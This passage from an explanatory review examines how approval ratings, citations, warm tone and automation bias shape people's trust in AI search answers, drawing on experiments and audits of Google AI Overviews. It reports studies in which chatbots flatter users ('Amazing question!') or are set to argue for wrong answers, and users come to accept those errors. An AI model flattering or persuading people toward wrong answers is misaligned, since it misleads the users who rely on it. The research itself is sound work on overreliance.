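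Much of the disagreement may come from how the sites ordered posts and comments. Reddit ranks by score, so an upvote moves a post to where more people see it, and a downvote can push a comment out of the 200 shown by default. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to this extra visibility. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by recency, so a vote changed a comment's score but not its position. An AI answer at the top of a results page also keeps its position whatever its rating, so the 2013 result is the better guide to how people respond to ratings on AI answers.

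If a search engine showed its ratings before people voted, an early thumbs-up from someone who merely liked the prose could make later votes more favorable. If the 2013 pattern held, undeserved praise would also last longer than undeserved blame. But a vote for a comment is weak evidence that the voter believes it, and neither experiment measured whether voters thought the comments were true.

### From cue to credibility

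Communication researchers study belief more directly, by showing people the same message with and without a cue and asking how credible it is. Many of them work from the MAIN model, which S. Shyam Sundar published in 2008. The name stands for four kinds of feature in digital media: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. According to the model, these features carry cues that trigger mental shortcuts, which affect how credible the message seems. An approval rating is an agency cue because it makes other users a kind of source, and it triggers the bandwagon heuristic. A label saying that a machine wrote the answer could affect credibility in the same way, through the machine heuristic.

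This chain can break at several points. The traveller might not notice the 87% line, or might notice it but think popularity has nothing to do with passport rules. An experiment that measures only the cue and the final judgment can show that the cue had an effect, but not that the bandwagon heuristic caused it.

The idea that people use shortcuts when they lack motivation or ability comes from dual-process theories. One of these, the elaboration likelihood model, describes a central route, in which people weigh the content of a message, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues. In the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken introduced in 1980, people can do both at once. A reader may study an answer carefully and still use its rating to settle a doubtful point. In a later version of the model, people keep thinking until they are as confident as the decision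 seems to require.

High stakes therefore only partly protect against overreliance. The traveller could lose the whole trip, so they should want more confidence than someone looking up a film's running time. But a high rating can supply that extra confidence, and if it does, they will stop before checking the embassy's website.

### How large the effect is

*Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?* (Wang, Chu and Huang, 2023) combined 161 results from 41 experimental studies and found that signs of popularity, such as the number of likes on a Facebook post, make messages seem slightly more credible on average. The effect was stronger for marketing messages, for sources who were not experts, and in collectivistic cultures.

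*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) covered a wider range of cues with fewer experiments. It included 18 studies, with 19 separate results and 14,188 participants. In this paper, source cues mark an author as an expert, an official body or otherwise reliable, and social cues are supposed to reflect other users' behaviour or feedback.

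| Experiments | Results | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0.307 | 0.217 to 0.396 |
| Source cues | 11 | 0.406 | 0.276 to 0.536 |
| Social cues | 8 | 0.185 | 0.100 to 0.269 |
| Students | 10 | 0.427 | 0.245 to 0.610 |
| Other participants | 9 | 0.210 | 0.119 to 0.300 |
| Offline | 4 | 0.530 | 0.228 to 0.833 |
| Online | 15 | 0.254 | 0.168 to 0.340 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a seven-point credibility scale have a standard deviation of 1.3, a g of 0.3 is a difference of about 0.4 points. Under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the cue would give a higher score than about 62% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect.

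A shift of this size can still matter for decisions. In the earlier hypothetical example, a cue raised acceptance of right answers from 80% to 88% and of wrong answers from 40% to 52%, a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The average shift for social cues, 0.185 standard deviations, would raise the same rates to about 85% and 47%. This conversion is rough because it assumes that a cue shifts acceptance as much as it shifts questionnaire scores.

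The average for social cues is also a poor estimate for approval ratings. Cao and colleagues classify only one of the eight studies behind it as testing a bandwagon cue. The others tested things like how recently an account had posted, how interactive it was and how emotional the message was. The 2023 analysis is more relevant, but it too covers social media and similar pages, and none of its examples are AI answers.

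All four offline experiments tested source cues on students, so the larger effects for source cues, for students and for offline settings partly come from the same few studies. An expert's name may well persuade people more than a crowd does, as other research also suggests, but these figures don't show by how much.

The size of the effect also varies by setting. The results ranged from −0.01 to 0.82, much more variation than chance would produce, so the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.65. Newer studies found smaller effects, with g falling by about 0.02 per year of publication. Cao and colleagues suggest that users have grown warier of bots and bought likes, or that research methods have improved, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

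### When high counts lower trust

Some experiments found that popularity had no effect, and a few found that too much of it lowered trust. *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 22 papers. In one experiment, readers found a Facebook post with 150 likes no more credible than one with 2. In another, readers found an answer on Facebook more believable when its author had many followers, but not more accurate or trustworthy, so it is hard to say what they had concluded.

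The cases where more approval lowered trust come from Twitter. People trusted an account with 7,000 followers more than one with 70 or 70,000. In a study of retweets, trust was highest for a post with 400 retweets, lower for one with 40, and lowest for one with 4,000. Jenkins and colleagues call this a reverse bandwagon heuristic, or snob effect, and attribute it to people's wish to think for themselves and stand apart from the crowd.

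Suspicion is at least as good an explanation. Four thousand retweets on a routine notice from a government agency may look bought. In another of the reviewed studies, however, people found a celebrity with 14.7 million followers more credible than one with fewer. If suspicion is the explanation, people object to numbers that don't fit the source. They would probably accept an 87% rating on a search answer, but might not accept a 100% rating from millions of users. The evidence for either explanation is limited. Most of the reviewed studies used students, and followers and retweets measure attention more than approval.

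Most of these findings concern how credible a message seemed, regardless of whether it was true. Wang and Lu (2022) showed 267 Twitter users a false message, a widespread conspiracy theory about COVID-19. The users found it more credible when it carried counts of likes, comments and retweets, and when someone close to them had retweeted it instead of a celebrity. High counts can therefore make people more likely to believe something false. The experiment didn't include a true story, so it can't show whether the counts also made people worse at telling true stories from false ones.

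## Why people accept wrong AI answers without any endorsement

If the traveller would have believed the wrong paragraph anyway, the 87% line made no difference. So the harm an endorsement can do depends on how often people accept wrong AI answers without one.

### From alarms to paragraphs

Some of the earliest evidence comes from flight simulators. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The researchers distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid failed to report it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence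 against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

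Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions and missed more unannounced events. In a second experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, and showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to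 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reports a simulation in which nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire, so anyone relying only on their answers would have thought them careful.

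Most differences between an AI answer and a cockpit alarm make the AI's errors harder to catch. The students could glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate, but the traveller has to leave the page to find the embassy's rules. An AI answer can also include reasons, which an alarm doesn't. A statement that many countries ask for three months' passport validity sounds well informed whether or not it applies to this trip. Errors of omission are also easy to make with prose. If the answer doesn't mention that the traveller needs a transit visa, they may never think to look for one.

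Some evidence suggests that the wording itself adds to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on hard questions about science, logic and probability. Some saw only a statement such as "The correct answer is: A". Others discussed the question with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and these conversations were substantially more persuasive. A search summary falls somewhere between the two, because it gives reasons but doesn't respond to the reader's doubts, and its makers presumably haven't instructed it to argue for a particular answer.

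### An answer in place of "I don't know"

A traveller who saw no AI answer might have realised that they didn't know the passport rules. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether an available AI answer makes people less likely to admit that they don't know something. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

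In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult an AI model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of a search page.

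| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The rest of the answers were wrong. In Study 4, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 38% of the questions wrong and people with AI got 92% wrong. People with AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one to measure this, average confidence on a 0-to-100 scale was 30 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and 38 without AI and 74 with it when money was at stake.

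Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But even with money at stake, people with AI declined far fewer questions than people without it. Under the payment rule in Study 4, the average participant would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. Larger sums might have made people more careful.

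Unlike the reluctant people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, Marcoccia's participants could see the AI's answer before giving their own, and those without AI had little confidence in their guesses. Most people who ask a search engine a question are probably in a similar position.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They also point to complacency, the tendency to check an automated aid less closely as trust in it grows, which Parasuraman and Manzey described in 2010. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues can't separate these explanations from a simpler one, that having an answer to hand makes it easier to write something down. Because the AI was nearly always wrong on the questions they used, the results also don't show how much people gain from accepting its answers when it is right.

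*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, some of them with an optional chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right answers on some problems and wrong ones on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time. Neither time pressure nor payment with immediate feedback removed the pattern.

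### The cost of checking

People use AI search partly to save effort, and checking an answer takes some of that effort again. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured the saving in a spring 2023 experiment. It asked 90 people to decide which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, that answered in plain text.

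The AI tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four pairs, its users chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for search engine users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fifth pair included a Toyota whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong, because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats folded down. On this pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, but only 47% of people with the AI tool did.

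Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer about the last pair of cars, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate information and chose the right one. Among people who asked a single question, those who got wrong answers had mostly pasted in the researchers' question, while those who got right answers had tended to rephrase it. Nobody who got a wrong answer followed up by asking about one car or one measurement. Afterwards, users of the AI tool rated its results no less reliable than search-engine users rated theirs, and rated the overall experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among search-engine users.

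To catch the error, participants would have had to look up each measurement separately, which was the work the tool had saved them. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment many more people asked a follow-up question when the tool marked doubtful figures in red. They were willing to spend the time once they had a reason to. Participants in the first experiment had just seen the tool handle four easy comparisons, and nothing about the fifth answer looked different.

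GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so errors like this one should now be rarer. But people may well catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, if a long run of good answers has given them less reason to check.

### Who checks

People are probably more likely to check an answer when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) put a web search button below a chatbot and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answers appeared automatically, and three were right and three were wrong.

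Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and 54 did so on some. The share who always checked is probably higher than in everyday searching, because participants knew the researchers were recording their visits and had a search button on every question.

Low trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking these websites. People were also more likely to check if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were not detectably more likely to check when its answer was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. Participants answered the questions about trust at the end, so the task itself may have influenced their replies.

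Even people who checked the chatbot's answers did not necessarily benefit. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, though consulting another AI tool did. The choice of questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues looked for topics on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that repeated the error.

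The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. Half the participants saw a warm version that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to continue the conversation. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have had about a 58% chance with the warm one.

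Yazan and colleagues correctly conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably made people more willing to accept any answer, with little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also did not measurably change how often they checked, or how often they found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. One reason for the last result may be that each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

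Trust may determine who checks an AI's answers, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments, experience corrected that trust only when people saw the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no warier of the model that had been misleading them. Users of AI search seldom get such prompt feedback, and people who ask about history or nutrition may never get any.

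People may also start out trusting a machine more than a person. Jones and colleagues found that people relied on the model 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. This would fit the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective and accurate, although the model's arguments may simply have been better.

### When acceptance is reasonable

Many of these results come from experiments in which the AI was wrong at least half the time. People who use a mostly accurate system are right to accept most of its answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues grant that following AI advice is usually rational. Even with a flawed aid, Skitka's students responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy more than wrong ones lowered it. If both effects stayed the same size, access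 to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time.

"Overreliance" can also suggest that the user is at fault. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term may reflect a misunderstanding of why people make errors when they use computer aids. The term encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Counting accepted wrong answers need not imply blame, because accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

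Checking every answer would be a poor policy. Suppose the traveller knows that 95% of such answers are right, and that ten minutes on the embassy's website would settle the matter. Checking twenty answers would take 200 minutes and catch one error on average, so it is worthwhile only if an error is worse than losing 200 minutes. A wrong running time for a film is never that bad, but a wrong answer about the passport clearly is. Checking the passport answer would still be worthwhile if 99% of answers were right, when an error would have to be worse than losing about 17 hours.

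A sensible user would therefore check some questions and not others, depending on the stakes and how likely the AI is to be wrong. The evidence that people do this is mixed. Marcoccia's participants did respond to stakes, since money made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. But 145 of Yazan's 199 participants treated all six questions alike. Not checking is hardest to defend in the case of Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were always right and had them on the same screen, though they were also busy with the joystick.

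Marcoccia's participants had better reason to trust the AI than their scores suggest. Nobody had told them that it would fail on these questions, and they may have had good experiences with other chatbots. Their average confidence of 76 out of 100 is harder to defend, because the answers were about obscure film details, a topic on which a cautious user might have expected a language model to struggle.

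### How much room is left for a cue

All 27 people who got a wrong answer about the Toyota accepted it, so no approval rating could have raised acceptance among them. A cue can raise acceptance more when fewer people already accept the answer. If a cue shifted acceptance as much as social cues shifted credibility in Cao and colleagues' analysis, it would raise a rate of 50% to about 57%, but a rate of 95% to only 97%.

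A cue might have more effect on whether people check an answer. It couldn't have reduced checking among the 63 participants in Yazan's experiment who never visited an ordinary website, but it could have misled the 82 who always did if a high rating had convinced them that they didn't need to search. However, these people tended to distrust chatbots, so they might also distrust a rating on a chatbot's answer.

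When people already accept nearly every answer, a favourable cue can raise acceptance only slightly, but an unfavourable one, such as "23% of users found this helpful", could lower it a great deal. Researchers who show these people only high ratings will therefore find little effect, even if the people take ratings seriously.

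## Experiments with ratings and citations on AI search answers

Li and Aral tested whether a low rating, such as "23% of users found this helpful", makes people trust real AI search answers less. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of whether removing the rating would lower trust. They ran the experiment from 20 March to 2 April 2024 and released it as a preprint in April 2025. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) still cited the preprint in *The Rise of AI Search* in February 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

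### Nine answers, six groups

The 4,927 participants were broadly representative of US adults, although only 9% were aged 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. Each participant read nine answers collected from Google's AI summaries in January 2024. Five answers dealt with policy disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The others covered government policy to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change.

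After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend.

Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups, which all read the same text. One group saw plain AI answers without links. The feedback group, with 857 people, saw the plain answers followed by the line "X% of users found generative information relevant to the topic helpful". For each answer, X was a random number either from 65 to 95 or from 5 to 35, so the same person saw high ratings on some answers and low ratings on others. The percentage was for AI information on the topic, which is a vaguer endorsement than a rating of the answer itself. The line also didn't include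 the number of voters.

The researchers described the feedback line to this group in advance, so its members were more likely to notice it than someone glancing at a results page. But everyone had agreed at the start to a study that might include fictitious information, so some may have discounted the percentages.

### High ratings, low ratings and no rating

Participants trusted an answer 0.213 points less when it had a low rating than when it had a high one (standard error 0.040), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They were also 0.286 points less willing to share an answer with a low rating.

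But the feedback group as a whole trusted the answers about as much as the group that saw no ratings. The difference was 0.018 points, with a standard error of 0.020. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group labels 500 times, 64% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large.

In their abstract, they write that positive feedback increases trust and negative feedback reduces it. Their reported tests don't quite establish this. They compared low ratings with high ones, and compared a mixture of the two with no rating, but they report no test of high ratings alone against no rating, which is the comparison needed for the traveller's case.

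The two published figures can stand in for the missing test if high and low ratings appeared equally often, which the paper does not state. Let h be the effect of a high rating and l the effect of a low one, both compared with no rating. Then

h − l = 0.213

(h + l) / 2 = 0.018

which gives an h of about +0.12 and an l of about −0.09. This is an inference from Li and Aral's results, and it depends on the split. If only a third of the ratings were low, the figures would be +0.09 and −0.12, and if two thirds were low, +0.16 and −0.05. In all three cases high ratings raise trust and low ratings reduce it, so the near-zero average for the feedback group probably hides two opposite effects.

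The margin of error is wide. The reported standard error of 0.020 seems to have been calculated as if each person's nine ratings came from nine different people, and the reshuffling implies a standard error of about 0.04. Using that figure and assuming an even split, the plausible range is roughly 0.04 to 0.21 for high ratings and −0.18 to 0 for low ones.

Even the top of the range for high ratings, +0.12 points, is a small effect. Li and Aral's regression results imply that trust scores had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so this is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If trust carried over fully into acceptance, a shift of that size in the earlier hypothetical example would raise acceptance of right answers from 80% to about 83% and of wrong answers from 40% to about 44%. The gap between high and low ratings is larger, about 0.17 standard deviations, which is close to the average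 effect that Cao and colleagues found for social cues on social media.

Mixing high and low ratings may have exaggerated the effects of both. Someone who has just seen a 12% rating may be more impressed by 87% than someone who sees ratings in the 80s under every answer. A search engine that displayed ratings would presumably show mostly favourable ones, and its users might soon stop noticing them. An experiment would have to compare people who saw only high ratings with people who saw none to rule out this exaggeration.

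We can also learn little from the experiment about whether people check answers, because the answers in the feedback group had no links to open. Li and Aral did record how long people spent on each page. People who saw that most users had found the information unhelpful rated the answer lower, but did not spend detectably longer on the page (0.4 seconds more, with a standard error of 1.5).

### Did the ratings make people trust wrong answers?

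Because the percentages were random, they did not indicate which answers were right. Participants could not know this, so it was reasonable for those who believed a poor rating to lower their trust.

Li and Aral noticed errors in two of the nine answers. The answer on fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer on vaccines recommended a booster every ten years only for people aged 19 to 26, although the source recommended it for a much wider age range.

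People trusted both of these faulty answers more when the answers carried randomly assigned high ratings, indicating that most users approved, than when they carried low ones. This is the experiment's best evidence that approval ratings can make people trust errors, and it is direct evidence about trust.

Li and Aral's experiment doesn't show that ratings impair discernment. Low ratings also reduced trust in most of the other answers, except those on immigration and healthcare. Li and Aral did not set out to compare right answers with wrong ones, and their material would have made that difficult. The five policy questions have no agreed correct answer, and the two faulty answers differ from the rest in subject as well as accuracy. A larger effect on vaccines than on gun control could mean that people have firmer opinions about guns.

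Li and Aral tested ratings but asked participants only for their opinions, not to act on what they read, so their data don't show whether ratings lead to overreliance. Such an effect is plausible, since people who trust a wrong answer more have less reason to reject it. Spatharioti and colleagues could count wrong decisions because their participants had to choose a car, but they didn't test ratings.

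The choice of topics could have weakened or strengthened the effect. A person who has argued about immigration for years has reasons to believe or doubt an answer regardless of how other users rated it, while a traveller who knows nothing about passport rules might rely on the rating more. But the traveller might also be more careful, because a wrong answer could ruin the trip, whereas Li and Aral's participants received $2.40 regardless of what they believed.

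### Links, highlights and explanations

For comparison with the ratings, the table shows how every group differed from the 814 people who saw plain AI answers. The last column gives the share of random reshuffles that produced a trust difference at least as large as the observed one.

| What the group saw | People | Trust | Willingness to share | Reshuffles as large (trust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
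| The same text as an ordinary search result | 842 | +0.04 | +0.14 | 27% |
| An introduction to how AI search works | 812 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 77% |
| Links to sources | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 | 3% |
| Coloured highlights for certainty | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 | under 1% |
| High and low approval ratings | 857 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 64% |

Believing that a text came from an AI made people less willing to share it, but the effect of this belief on trust could easily be due to chance. The introduction, which Li and Aral adapted from Google's account of the benefits and limits of AI search, made no difference on average.

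Highlighting had the largest effect. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. People trusted answers with only orange highlights 0.338 points less than answers with both colours, a larger gap than the one between low and high ratings. The two comparisons are not quite alike, but a warning on a particular sentence may well influence people more than strangers' low ratings of a whole topic.

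Links raised trust by 0.091 points, similar to the estimate for high ratings. Links matter more in practice because they are so common. Aral and colleagues found sources on 92% of Google's AI answers to questions that did not mention Covid, but it is unclear how often search engines show approval ratings to the public.

The most widely quoted result is that participants trusted answers with bad links about as much as answers with good ones. Li and Aral made second versions of seven of the nine answers, each with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers in the altered version. Trust in those was 0.021 points lower, with a standard error of 0.014, so a drop of more than about 0.05 is unlikely.

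The evidence on "hallucinated citations" is weaker than the phrase suggests, because each altered answer had only one bad link. Readers who didn't open that link had no way to notice the problem. Five of the seven alterations were broken links, and for these the result is fairly precise. For the two irrelevant links, the estimated drop was 0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, which is too imprecise to rule out that an irrelevant link removed the whole benefit of having links.

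The inflation answer, which was not part of that comparison, is more telling. Its original links included the article on fighting deflation, whose title alone should have made a careful reader suspicious. Yet links significantly raised trust in this answer, as they did for only two of the other eight.

Links also raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology. Li and Aral conclude that these groups are more vulnerable to false citations. They may be right, but these groups also trusted AI answers less to begin with, so the larger increase may partly reflect their trust catching up with that of other participants.

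### Citations that nobody opens

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) explicitly describes citations as social proof. In March 2024, the researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations.

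The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address. The researchers' software entered each finished answer into Google and used the top results as citations, so GPT-4 had not used these pages to write the answer. Some participants got these results, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

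Subtracting one from the other puts random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust, but they report only one direct comparison of random citations with none, and it covers only answers whose citations people checked. Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below answers without citations. The claim that even random citations raise trust may be right, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

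Participants rarely checked citations, hovering over one on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), though 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. More people checked at least once when answers had five citations (59 of 101) than when they had one (24 of 96). People who checked an answer tended to trust it less. Doubt may have led them to check, or seeing the addresses may have lowered their trust, but the correlation doesn't show which.

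The penalty for random citations is puzzling because participants rarely checked the links, and a person who never hovered over them couldn't have known they were random. If participants checked a tenth of the randomly cited answers, the checked answers' average rating of 7.55 would explain only about a quarter of the 0.27-point drop. Ding and colleagues also tested whether discovering a random link made participants trust later answers less, and found no such decline. Chance probably explains much of the rest of the drop. Each person stayed in one group for all ten questions, so a few habitually generous or harsh raters could shift a group's average, and the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent. The same problem makes the overall benefit of citations less certain than it looks.

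In *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, Cho and Lim (2026) tracked the eye movements of 23 students as they read chatbot answers with sources in four layouts. The students noticed cards above the text almost immediately and bare web addresses below each section last. Their reported trust did not detectably differ between layouts, though a modest difference might not show up in a sample of 23. Cho and Lim also cite a survey across 45 markets in which 4% of people said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot's answer to the source, compared with 19% for search engines.

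### Is a citation social proof?

Ding and colleagues argue that a citation signals to users that some source endorses the answer. Their experiment gives this view some support, because on nine answers in ten, participants saw only a number in brackets, so the content of the source can't have persuaded them. Cho and Lim describe an earlier study in which one participant admitted to checking only that sources existed, which is much like how others might use an approval rating.

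The main difficulty with treating citations as social proof is that the people who wrote the cited page have usually never seen the answer, whereas a user who clicks the thumbs-up has at least looked at it and liked it. An embassy's web page, for example, can be cited for a wrong statement about passports without the embassy's approval. The AI system, or software working with it, chooses the page. An unopened citation is therefore closer to the system's own assurance that the answer is supported than to an endorsement by other people.

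A citation can also be false, because the page may not support the statement it is cited for. But an 87% approval rating is accurate if 87% of voters clicked the button, even when the answer is wrong.

If people read citations as a count of supporters, five should persuade them more than one, much as three opponents swayed Asch's students far more than one did. Ding and colleagues found no more trust with five citations than with one. This does not settle the question, because trust was already above 8 out of 10 with a single citation, which left limited room for it to rise, and five bracketed numbers may not bring to mind five separate supporters.

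Ding and colleagues also offer a competing explanation for the rise in trust. People may trust an answer more because they could check it, whether or not they do, just as a shop that offers refunds can seem more reliable to customers who never return anything. On this account, the link raises trust by giving people a way to check the answer, and the agreement of others plays no part.

An experiment could test whether citations raise trust because they signal agreement or because readers can check them. It would compare a working link with an unlinked line such as "Three other websites agree". If the line raised trust as much as the link, agreement would be the more likely cause. If only the link raised trust, the cause would be the chance to check. Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues ran this comparison.

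It seems better to treat a citation as a claim to evidence, even though many readers respond to it as a sign of approval. On this view, experiments on citations show that people give credit for support they have not examined. This makes a similar response to ratings more plausible, but the experiments do not measure how strong that response is. The distinction between evidence and approval is less clear when the cited page itself displays other people's opinions, as a forum thread with hundreds of upvotes does. A reader who opens such a page finds ordinary social proof, with all the weaknesses of votes on a website.

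### How often the sources support the answer

If readers seldom open citations, it matters how often the cited pages support the answer. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending searches to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into single factual claims and look for each claim in the pages its overview cited.

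| Result for 98,020 claims | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Absent from the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

Unsupported claims made up 11.0% of all claims, and about 42% of the overviews had none. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

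The 11% is probably too high for these searches. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers also counted some claims about forecasts and school closures as unsupported because the source had changed by the time they saved it.

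In *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions explain part of the gap. Their questions averaged 44 words, and many came from longer conversations, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport. But difficulty can't explain much of the gap, because support fell only from 52% on the simplest health questions to 46% on the most complex, before correction for the software's errors. The health topic doesn't explain it either, since health had the highest rate of support in the earlier audit, at 95%, though this was based on only 74 overviews.

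Differences in method probably explain more of the gap. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the citations attached to each statement. The second test is stricter but closer to what readers experience when they click the link beside a sentence. The two teams also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues' program disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements and was too strict in 16 of those cases, so they corrected the raw figure of 47.1% upwards.

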